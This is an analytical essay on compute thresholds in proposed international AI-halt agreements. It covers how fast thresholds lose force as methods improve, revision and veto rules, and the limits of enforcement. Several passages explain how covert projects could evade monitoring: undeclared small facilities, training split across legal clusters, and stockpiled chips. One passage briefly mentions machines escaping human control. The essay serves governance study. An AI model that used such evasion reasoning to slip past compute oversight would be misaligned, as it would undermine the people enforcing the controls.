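The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has two main thresholds. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report a training run in advance and inspectors must approve it. Smaller runs need no approval. The table shows what the ban's threshold would have to be, in FLOP, to keep forbidding the same capability.

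| Years since signing | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^18 |
| Time until the ban reaches the monitoring line | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

The 3× rate is the familiar one for pre-training, 10× is the central estimate for catch-up progress, and 60× is the highest estimate Barnett cites. If a halt slowed research so that the compute needed fell only 20-fold in three years, as in the earlier illustration, the ban's threshold would by then be 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

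The technical body that runs the agreement may test models trained in the gap between the two lines to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and whether the thresholds need to change. Once the ban reaches 10^22 FLOP, nobody may train in that range, and the body loses its best legal source of evidence. To keep getting this evidence, it would have to lower the monitoring line too.

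A third threshold has less room to fall. Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. They accept that states can't stop people from using released models, but think states can prevent large modifications. This limit starts only ten times above the monitoring line, so it would reach that line in about two years if it fell 3× a year, one year at 10× and seven months at 60×. Those rates are for training from scratch, though, and the compute needed to improve a released model may fall faster or slower.

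The way an agreement counts operations can also weaken a limit. Chips can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. If the agreement counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could do twice as many operations under the same limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

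### How long can a threshold stand unchanged?

The threshold stays fixed between revisions while the compute needed keeps falling. If revisions are τ years apart, the threshold is too high by a factor of g^τ just before each revision.

| Time between revisions | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| One year | 3× | 10× | 60× |
| Three years | 27× | 1,000× | 216,000× |

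Overseers can close this gap in advance by setting each new threshold low enough for the end of the interval. If they revise the threshold yearly and the rate is 10× a year, it would start each year at a tenth of the limit needed that day. For most of the year, the agreement would then forbid more than it has to.

Scher and colleagues build in a margin of this kind. They describe DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as near the state of the art in August 2025, and they set the ban at a third of that compute. The margin lasts a year if the compute needed for the same capability falls 3× a year, but less than six months at 10× and a little over three months at 60×. Since AI had advanced before anyone could sign such an agreement, part of the margin would already be gone when it took effect.

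Recommendations for how often to revise thresholds vary widely. Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months", according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023. Scher and colleagues call for a review conference every three years, but they allow threshold changes between conferences and say the interval may need to be shorter.

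Revising the threshold every two months would keep the error from delay small, but overseers would still have to know the rate of catch-up progress, and they can't learn much about it in two months. Estimates of that rate depend on a handful of record-setting models, so one unusually efficient release could make the measured rate jump. A sensible authority might lower the threshold often, in small steps, and change its estimate of the rate only once or twice a year. It would still need a way to act at once if someone published a much better method.

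### What other proposals would forbid

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. In his summary of the treaty, Miotti writes that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" as algorithms improve. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight later proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and several co-authors, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two also limit processing speed, the number of operations a facility can perform each second.

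| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban on speed (FLOP per second) | Licensing or monitoring of speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP per second |
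| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP per second |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, one that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in three years, so the gap between the bans equals about three years of progress. At 3× a year, it equals a little over six. In each of the three later proposals with two thresholds, the ban is exactly 100 times higher than the threshold for licensing or monitoring. A capability that needs just enough compute to be banned today would fall to the lower threshold in about four years at 3× a year, or two at 10×.

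A limit on speed prevents a developer from finishing a forbidden run quickly. At the highest speed that *A Narrow Path* allows, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes over three years. Under *Keep the Future Human*, it takes 116 days. If the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold in a year, a developer at the maximum speed could then reach it in 116 days under the first proposal and 12 days under the second. Lowering the limit on total compute would make the smaller run illegal, but only a lower speed limit would restore the delay.

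Miotti in 2023 and Scher in 2025 both proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP. The later ban allows much more capable AI, because a given capability took less compute by then. To forbid the same capabilities in 2025, the limit would have had to fall to about 10^23 if that compute fell 3× a year, or 10^22 if it fell 10× a year. *A Narrow Path* set its ban 1,000 times higher than Miotti's first one. The proposals have different aims, so these comparisons don't show that the later figures are wrong.

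Some proposals make an exception for an international laboratory. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper originally written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, recommends allowing only a multinational institution to train above the limit. It would study how to control advanced AI. But if its researchers found more efficient methods and these leaked, the limit for everyone else would have to fall faster, so the agreement would depend on the laboratory's secrecy as much as on the limit itself.

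### When inspectors can no longer find the violation

A lower threshold forbids smaller training runs, which fit in smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term *enforcement breaking point* for the point at which a means of enforcement stops working. They look for it in three tasks: watching the chips in registered facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared facilities.

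As an agreement lowers its thresholds, the search for undeclared facilities fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open methods, especially satellite images, can still find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. Smaller data centres are much harder to detect because they look more like other buildings and there are many more of them. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a state deliberately hides a facility, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

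The figure of 10,000 rests on one analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every one in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which are too few to establish a precise boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, and that sales records and informants can reveal what images do not. But they leave out legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors well before technical limits do.

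The other two tasks, watching registered chips and tracking new ones, stay feasible for longer. Inspectors watch registered chips one by one, so a smaller forbidden run doesn't make any single chip harder to watch, although the total cost rises as more facilities become able to break the rule. As a last resort, the operator can cut the power. Tracking new chips is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and their key parts. A secret chip factory might become practical if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous AI, but it would still be larger than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose track of data centres first.

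We can convert the breaking point into a training threshold. If an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the breakout example, 10,000 of them perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many chips it takes to reach each ban's threshold in a year.

| Ban | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Compared with the breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | about 79,000 | 8 times larger |
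| 10^25 FLOP | about 790 | 13 times smaller |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 79 | 126 times smaller |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP starts somewhat above the breaking point. If the threshold had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach that point in less than two years, or in about 11 months at a factor of 10. The two lower bans start well below the breaking point. Enforcing them depends from the first day on tracking chips, checking records and protecting informants, because inspectors can't count on spotting a facility of 79 chips.

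Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. By their optimistic estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a forbidden training run on such a cluster would be impractical.

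That protection weakens as the limit falls. After one year of progress at 3× a year, the permitted cluster could exceed the reduced limit in eight months, and after two years in less than three months. At 10× a year, it could do so in ten weeks after one year and in one week after two. To keep the delay at two years, overseers would have to cut the permitted cluster after one year to about five chips at 3×, or to fewer than two at 10×. Scher and colleagues mention a possible cut to eight chips, which would make up for less than eight months of progress at 3× and less than four at 10×.

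Barnett describes another reason to shrink unmonitored clusters. If developers learned to train one model across many small sites, the whole run could be illegal even though each site was legal. Limiting the memory of these clusters might prevent this. If it didn't, overseers could allow fewer chips in each cluster, but that would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

Good tracking of new chips would ease the problem over time, because a hidden facility could then use only chips made before the agreement, and AI chips typically last a few years. But methods may improve faster than chips wear out. Even if half of the hidden chips failed every year, the facility's effective computing power would grow 1.5 times a year if methods became 3 times as efficient each year, and 5 times a year if they became 10 times as efficient.

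Better monitoring equipment may also arrive too late for the lowest thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Over those five and a half to eight years, a limit that falls only 3× a year would drop by a factor of 420 to 6,600. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think owners could add such devices to existing chips within one to two years once governments are tracking those chips.

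### When the limit catches ordinary work

A high threshold affects few people. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, count this among the main advantages of compute thresholds. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialized hardware, so a rule for such models spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. Miotti makes a similar case in his policy paper for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, which he compares to the size of ChatGPT. He argues that most AI research with concrete uses, such as detecting cancer, doesn't depend on ever larger models.

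Scher and colleagues set the monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since 16 H100s need a week to get there. This advantage disappears as the limit falls. On the same assumptions, a single H100 would reach 10^21 FLOP in 12 days and 10^20 in little more than a day. A monitoring line that low would cover student projects.

The ban itself would eventually forbid work that was once routine. The larger model in the original Transformer paper took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A ban threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP would drop below that in nearly ten years if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in a little over four and a half if it fell by a factor of 10. If the rates held, a run that small could by then produce the capability the agreement was meant to prevent, but most people doing runs of that size would be trying to do something else.

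Inspectors would also have far more work. For each run above the monitoring line, a developer has to hand over the training code, give access to the data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve the run in writing. A few large companies could manage this, but it would be much harder for a hospital with patient records or a university department with dozens of small projects.

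Exemptions can reduce the damage. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body permit larger supervised runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. As the ban's threshold falls, more projects need permission, and inspectors have to judge what a model is for instead of just adding up operations, which removes much of the simplicity that makes a compute limit attractive. An applicant could also describe a general model as a medical one, so inspectors would need enough expertise to tell the difference.

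Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the ban threshold falls to the monitoring threshold after about four years if the cost of a fixed capability falls 3× a year, and after about two years if it falls 10× a year. By then, the ban covers runs that a small unmonitored cluster can finish in a week. Lowering the threshold therefore keeps a capability out of reach for only a few years unless something also slows the fall in costs. This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

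### Why existing laws move their lines up

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, but to regulate models rather than ban them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act permits updates to the threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, has no automatic formula for them.

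That paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly, because developers use more compute every year. At the pace the paper reports, a doubling about every six months, the largest training runs grow 16-fold in two years, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Regulators who want to concentrate on the few most advanced models have to raise the threshold.

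American policymakers have also preferred a threshold near the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the threshold, and the bill would have given that task to the state's Government Operations Agency. The EU leaves revisions of its own threshold to its AI Office.

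As Pistillo and colleagues explain, the final version of SB 1047 added a condition that a model was covered only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, a run that costs just over $100 million this year would cost about $77 million next year and no longer be covered. Where the cost condition determines coverage, the compute threshold would therefore rise by 30% a year without anyone deciding to raise it.

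A regulator concerned with a fixed danger would have to lower its threshold instead. Suppose the EU wanted to keep covering every model at least as capable as those that 10^25 FLOP could produce in June 2024, when it adopted the Act. By June 2026, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed for a given capability fell 3× a year, or to 10^23 if it fell 10× a year. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt some models more capable than those the Act first covered. That may be reasonable for a law if society has adapted to such models, but not for an agreement to renounce them.

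### Is compute the right thing to limit?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objects to compute thresholds more fundamentally. Part of her case, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, is that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, so compute is a limited guide to risk. People also disagree about what to count. A threshold for the first phase of training misses the compute that developers use for later training or for running the finished model longer before it answers.

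Defenders reply that a threshold only has to sort models roughly. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues also describe it as a trigger for further scrutiny and say it needs a way to be updated. They accept that compute doesn't measure how harmful a model is. If a law covers a harmless model, its developer does some tests and files some reports, after which the regulator can leave the model alone.

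This is a good answer for the EU, but it works less well for an agreement that bans training. A developer who may not train a model can't show afterwards that it would have been harmless. The answer also doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they are never sent for testing. Such misses become more common as methods improve, and under a ban they may be impossible to undo.

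The draft by Scher and colleagues has something like a filter between its monitoring threshold and its ban. In that range, the technical body can inspect a model during training and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned without any test of the model's abilities. The ban therefore relies more heavily on compute than monitoring does. A misplaced monitoring threshold leads to unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection, while a misplaced ban threshold stops useful work or permits the forbidden capability.

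Other measures have faults too, and Scholefield and colleagues report several that Heim and Koessler identified. A model's design is hard to express as a number, and nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it tends to rise and fall with training compute and is harder to monitor.

A limit on capability would fit the purpose best, and it wouldn't have to fall when methods improved. The campaign group PauseAI combines a compute limit with a ban on models that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4, but it admits that capability is hard to predict and the ban hard to enforce. Tests on finished models come too late for a ban and are difficult to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test of that dangerous skill, but isn't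 necessarily dangerous if it passes. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon.

AI companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies, but they mostly state them in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to turn one of them into a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to doubling the rate of progress, or making two years' normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3× a year, a normal year's progress is equivalent to having 9 times as much compute, and a year at double the rate is equivalent to having 81 times as much. The paper proposes measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and comparing it with each company's past trend.

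Even this threshold can drift. If progress has sped up, a trend that starts in 2024 is steeper than one that starts earlier, so a company has to improve faster before it counts as having doubled the rate. A longer period gives a more precise trend but may include years of slower progress. A treaty that used such a test would have to fix the starting date and the index in advance. The index would also need new questions as models learned the old ones, and each change could alter what a given score means.

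An agreement could also regulate developers instead of models, by requiring every organisation that spends more than a set amount on AI research to accept inspectors, whatever it trains. Inspectors could then see experiments and private methods as well as final runs, and the rule wouldn't go out of date as quickly when training methods improved. But falling costs let smaller organisations reach the same capability, so the spending threshold would have to come down too. And a government secretly breaking the agreement wouldn't declare its project. For a promise not to build a capability, rules for developers can supplement a compute limit but hardly replace it.

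### Who can lower the limit, and who can block it

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, proposes changes to the thresholds. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first the Council has two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's actions.

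Scher and colleagues see this as protection against pressure to relax the agreement, since neither power can weaken it alone. That reasoning is sound for most arms treaties, because their limits don't loosen over time. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and years later that limit still allowed the same size of explosion. But an unchanged limit in FLOP allows more capability every year, so a government that wants a weaker agreement only has to prevent votes that would lower the threshold.

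Both governments would have reasons to withhold consent to a lower threshold. A cut imposes immediate costs on the companies that train near the limit, while everyone shares the benefit, which is a smaller chance of a future danger. The country with the larger AI industry bears more of the cost. A government may also know from its own laboratories that methods have improved faster than others think, and keep quiet because the old threshold now allows it to do more. Either government could also withhold consent to win an unrelated concession, such as one on trade.

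Other treaties give little reason for optimism. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes through a procedure easier than amendment, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement likewise leaves thresholds to the technical body. But each power keeps its veto, so an easier procedure speeds up only the changes that both accept.

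Miotti's 2023 treaty also doesn't oblige states to lower the threshold, though it requires them to meet every year and acknowledges that dangerous AI will take less compute over time. States would later create an international agency with the power to adjust the threshold. The agency's ability to act against a major power's wishes would depend on rules that the treaty leaves to further negotiations.

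The treaty could make reductions automatic, so that the threshold falls by a fixed factor every few months unless the Council agrees to stop it. A government that blocked every vote would then make the agreement stricter instead of looser. The parties would also settle the dispute once, before either knew exactly which companies each later cut would hurt.

The difficulty is choosing the factor. If the treaty lowers the limit 3× a year and the compute needed falls 10×, the limit is 37 times too high after three years. If the treaty lowers the limit 10× a year and the compute needed falls only 3×, the limit is 37 times too low after three years and forbids much harmless work. A government that gains from strict limits, perhaps because its own AI industry is small, could then refuse to correct the mistake.

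The treaty could instead tie the threshold to measurements. Each year, the technical body would find the least compute that any declared run had used to reach a fixed score, and lower the threshold in proportion. But the draft allows only approved methods in runs above the monitoring line, so the measurement would miss better methods that a state had developed in secret. States would also have a reason to make their declared runs look inefficient. The body could reduce this problem by training test models itself, but it would then be doing some of the research that the agreement restricts.

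A mixture of the two would probably work best. The threshold could fall automatically at a cautious rate, such as 3× a year, with a vote needed only to cut it faster or to stop a reduction. If it needed to fall 10× a year and one government vetoed every additional cut, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years, compared with 1,000 times if it had never moved. The Director-General's emergency power would cover sudden jumps, but 30 days is a short time for two rival governments to agree. A longer period, or a rule that the cut stays in force until both vote to lift it, would make the power more useful. Either change would also give one official more control over both countries' AI industries than either government might accept.

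## Is the option that grows back worth what was given up?

When a state regains the ability to build what it renounced, the value of that ability depends partly on what others have done since the state signed. A model that would have led the world at the time of signing may still be the best four years later, or companies elsewhere may be giving away a better one.

### Cheaper methods also help the leader

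Pilz and colleagues consider three groups of developers: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. Each group's spending stays constant, and all benefit equally from better methods and chips. The large investors reach a new capability, X, first. The companies and then the individuals can later afford X too (the access effect), but by then the large investors have reached a further capability, Y, with the same spending (the performance effect).

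Suppose that at signing a state has a hundredth of the leader's compute, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of three each year. The state reaches the level the leader had at signing after ln(100)/ln(3) years, or about 4.2. The table gives each side's training compute, adjusted for better methods, as a multiple of what the leader had at signing. In the last column, the leader's compute also grows 4× a year, roughly the pace of the largest training runs since 2010.

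| Years since signing | State | Leader with constant compute | Leader with growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 9 | 144 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 100 | about 33,000 |

Faster progress in methods would not improve the state's position relative to the leader. If methods improved 10× a year, in two years the state would make the hundredfold gain it needs to reach the leader's old level, but the leader's methods would improve by the same factor. If the leader's compute also grows, the state falls further behind. If that growth had begun before signing, the state would be 1.9 years behind at the start and 4.2 years behind when it reached the old level.

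The example assumes that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, but Mertens and colleagues find that some stay private, which would slow the state down. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that the gap with the leading developers could narrow if those developers put safety ahead of capability. The leaders also can't increase their spending exponentially forever.

### What the old level is worth when some stop, and when all stop

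If other states keep developing AI, the state that stopped regains its old level of capability but not its old rank. It may not recover its old markets either. The first companies to offer a capability can build it into products that customers find hard to leave, and use their early profits to expand. Pilz and colleagues think such advantages can last even after competitors catch up in performance.

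If every capable state stops, the leader in the table stays at 1, and the weaker state catches up after 4.2 years. Regaining the old level then restores nearly everything the state gave up. The capability could even be worth more than before. If two rivals both had it when they signed, it gave neither an advantage over the other, but after both gave it up, a state that secretly rebuilt it would be the only one to have it.

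That advantage lasts only until the other state rebuilds the capability too, and the other state's costs have also been falling. If the rivals are about equally able to break out, going first may gain a state only a few months' lead. Whether that lead matters depends on what the state wants the capability for.

### Uses that need a fixed level and uses that need a lead

If a power grid's defences haven't changed, a model with the ability to help a novice break into it is equally useful to the attacker whether it is the best in the world or five years old. When algorithms trade shares against each other, however, a small advantage in speed can win most of the profit, and an old model may earn nothing. Pilz and colleagues also give law as an example of competition in which a small lead can bring a large reward. Much military and economic advantage likewise depends on staying ahead of rivals,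 who are improving too.

Ordinary computer crime seems to need only a fixed level of AI capability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague and unskilled, and the models did much of the technical work. Neither model was at the frontier by June 2026, and Uren thinks the hacker could have automated the attacks just as well with a Qwen model running on his own computer.

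A government that already employs skilled hackers would gain less from such help than this man did. The same applies to biological weapons, where much of the concern is about people without expert training. A capability that needs only a fixed level of AI may therefore be dangerous in the hands of many small groups without adding much to a large state's power. The most valuable capabilities the state gave up may be those that depend on being ahead.

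### Does a lead matter less as models approach perfection?

A lead could lose its value if models became nearly as good as a task requires. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even a vastly larger budget would barely improve their performance. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the advantage of a larger budget will shrink more generally. The loss in text prediction falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so developers with small fixed budgets should eventually come close to those that spend exponentially more. If they are right, a renouncing state could regain most of its old rank even while outsiders continued development.

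A later paper from the same group at MIT limits this conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask for which measures of performance, P, the following difference shrinks to zero as time, t, passes:

P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

Both developers start with compute C0. The smaller one's effective compute, C, grows by a factor of a each year through better methods and chips. The larger one's grows by a greater factor, b, because it also spends more each year. If the performance measure, P, has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap in P between the developers always closes. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than log log C, given some conditions on the shape of the curve. That is extremely slow growth, since squaring C adds only about 0.7 to log log C.

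The same skill can give either answer, depending on how someone measures it. Fogelson and colleagues derive from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute makes about twice as many errors. Suppose this holds for each step of a long task, and that one error ruins the task:

| Errors per step, leader and state | Leader completes 100-step tasks | State completes 100-step tasks | Task length each completes half the time |
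|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 13% | 2% | 34 and 17 steps |
| 0.5% and 1% | 61% | 37% | 138 and 69 steps |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 95% | 90% | about 1,390 and 690 steps |

On tasks of 100 steps, the leader's advantage grows at first and then nearly disappears. But at every stage the leader can handle tasks twice as long as a state that is behind can. That state can eventually stop worrying about the leader if it needs only the 100-step task, but not if it competes on ever longer projects.

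This convergence may also come too late to matter. If each halving of errors takes 90 times the compute, getting from the first row to the last takes more than ten years, even if methods improve 10× a year. An agreement could end long before then. Until the convergence, a state whose rivals carried on would regain a capability with real uses but little competitive value.

### Having a model is not the same as using it widely

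A state needs far more compute to use a model across its economy than to run a few copies. Pilz and colleagues stress that a developer's compute determines how many copies it can deploy, as well as how good a model it can train. This is one reason to think the regained option is worth less than the one the state gave up.

Until now, anyone who could train a frontier model could also run it widely. If one copy runs on ten chips, a training cluster of 10,000 chips, the smaller of Barnett's two figures, can run 1,000 copies once training is over. If the compute needed falls 10× a year for training and 3× a year for running the model, then after three years ten chips can train an equally good model in the same time but can run only 27 copies. A small covert project would have the capability without the large workforce of copies that used to come with it.

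This argument is much weaker for a state that keeps large data centres for permitted AI. If it still had all 10,000 chips, it could run 27,000 copies after three years. Its problem would be hiding the forbidden model from inspectors, who could try to detect forbidden work or check that the chips ran only approved models.

Barnett would reply that the most dangerous uses may not need many copies. His concerns include models that can do AI research, because they could produce better methods without another large training run. Containing such a model could require monitoring even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. So a shortage of compute would limit a state's economic gains, and perhaps its gains in a long war, more than it would limit the harm a single secret project could do.

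### Can others prepare in time?

The regained option is also worth less if other countries have used the intervening years to protect themselves. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz make a similar point about what they call the critical period. They add that governments may sometimes want to lengthen it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

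Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping dangerous AI away from malicious groups by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks trying to do this indefinitely would fail and also threaten people's freedom. To explain why, she imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling until anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

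Her alternative is to delay the spread of a capability for a limited time and use that time to prepare defenses. For cyberattacks, this could mean training the operators of essential services and building the newest models' abilities into defensive software. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't use AI, so they could continue under an agreement that restricted it.

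The main criticism is that a buffer achieves nothing by itself. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare it to a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but many vulnerable old people remained unvaccinated and its vaccines were weaker than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. They also list the drawbacks of waiting: useful models reach the public later, outsiders can't check developers' claims, and a few favoured organisations get access before everyone else.

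They want to keep restrictions, but they also want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. A hospital or water company may not have the staff or money to do this itself. An early test began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave the model Mythos to a small group of organisations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Mythos and other new models have helped people find flaws faster, but repairs have not sped up as much. The trial has lasted only a few months, but it suggests that time alone won't produce defences.

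Uren goes further than Ee and Kraprayoon. He thinks efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail, and would concentrate on securing government and private computer systems. Both sides agree that defences matter, but they disagree about whether a delay is worth what must be given up for it. A delay is easier to justify if defenders have a funded plan for using it.

Biology is harder because better models may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model. An article in Lawfare argues from the spread of open protein models that prevention can't be America's only strategy, so the speed of its response matters. The two positions are compatible, but if the attacker has the advantage, a faster response will reduce the harm without removing the danger. The *International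 AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested.

### How an agreement changes the buffer

An agreement could give defenders much longer than they have now. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, while a state with a thousandth of the compute needed for a capability would take three years to regain it if the requirement fell tenfold each year. If AI systems sped up their own development, the present lag behind the frontier could become even shorter. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term *adaptation lag* for safety measures and governance falling behind rapid change. A halt would at least stop new dangers from arising while defenders dealt with the old ones.

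The agreement would also take away some of the defenders' tools, because nobody could use the forbidden models to find software flaws or design vaccines. Defenders may not know what to prepare for if the agreement forbids a capability that no one has yet built. In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a specific danger, so an agreement that stops AI well short of that danger may give defenders years in which they have only a vague idea of the threat.

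Toner's argument is also mainly about protecting society from terrorists and other people who misuse AI, not from states, and she says her reasoning doesn't cover machines that escape human control. Pilz and colleagues note that defenders with frontier models have their largest advantage against individuals. A determined state can train models much closer to the frontier, so it may find ways around defences that would stop a criminal. Preparation therefore reduces the value of attacks on ordinary targets more than it reduces the value of a lead over a rival.

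### Why the regained option might be worth more

In the earlier example of a very large training run, the price of using the option fell from $70 million to $1.2 million in three years. The difference hardly matters to a great power, but it could decide whether a small state goes ahead. A smaller project is also easier to hide and wastes less money if it fails. But a state caught breaking its promise may face sanctions, lose trade or provoke its rivals into building the same thing, and these consequences don't shrink as the price of computing falls.

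Waiting can be valuable too. Suppose a state thinks a capability is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 units or a loss of 10, leaving aside the cost of building it. If the state builds it now, its expected gain is zero. If it can first learn which outcome to expect, it will build only in the good case, so its expected gain is 5. A state that signs an agreement and keeps its chips could watch how the technology develops elsewhere and whether other parties comply, then decide later.

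If a use depends on having a lead, a state that waits for more information may lose the benefit to a rival that goes first. If all states stop, they may learn little about the forbidden capability, so the uncertainty that makes waiting attractive could remain. The option to wait is therefore worth most when the use needs only a fixed level of capability and somebody else is still doing the research.

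Barnett expects that some governments may stockpile chips before a ban so that they still have unmonitored AI after it begins. Those governments would be giving up less than they appear to, and rivals who suspected this would value their promise less. Accurate records of existing chips would help, but Barnett doubts that states would readily open secret military data centres to inspectors.

The same facts that make a promise harder to rely on can also make a state more willing to sign it. Barnett worries most that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI, and he classes continued progress in algorithms and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. By comparison, a state that stops can probably start again later. It may lose its rank and some experienced staff, but the old capability will usually be cheaper to build than when it stopped. A state unsure whether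 AI is too dangerous therefore risks less by pausing than it would if the pause were permanent.

### Fixed terms, reviews and renewal

A lasting promise not to build a capability can't depend on that capability staying expensive. Pilz and colleagues think a pause probably works only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability. In a longer pause, falling costs gradually let more developers reach it (the access effect), and even global coordination with strict oversight of compute may not give full control.

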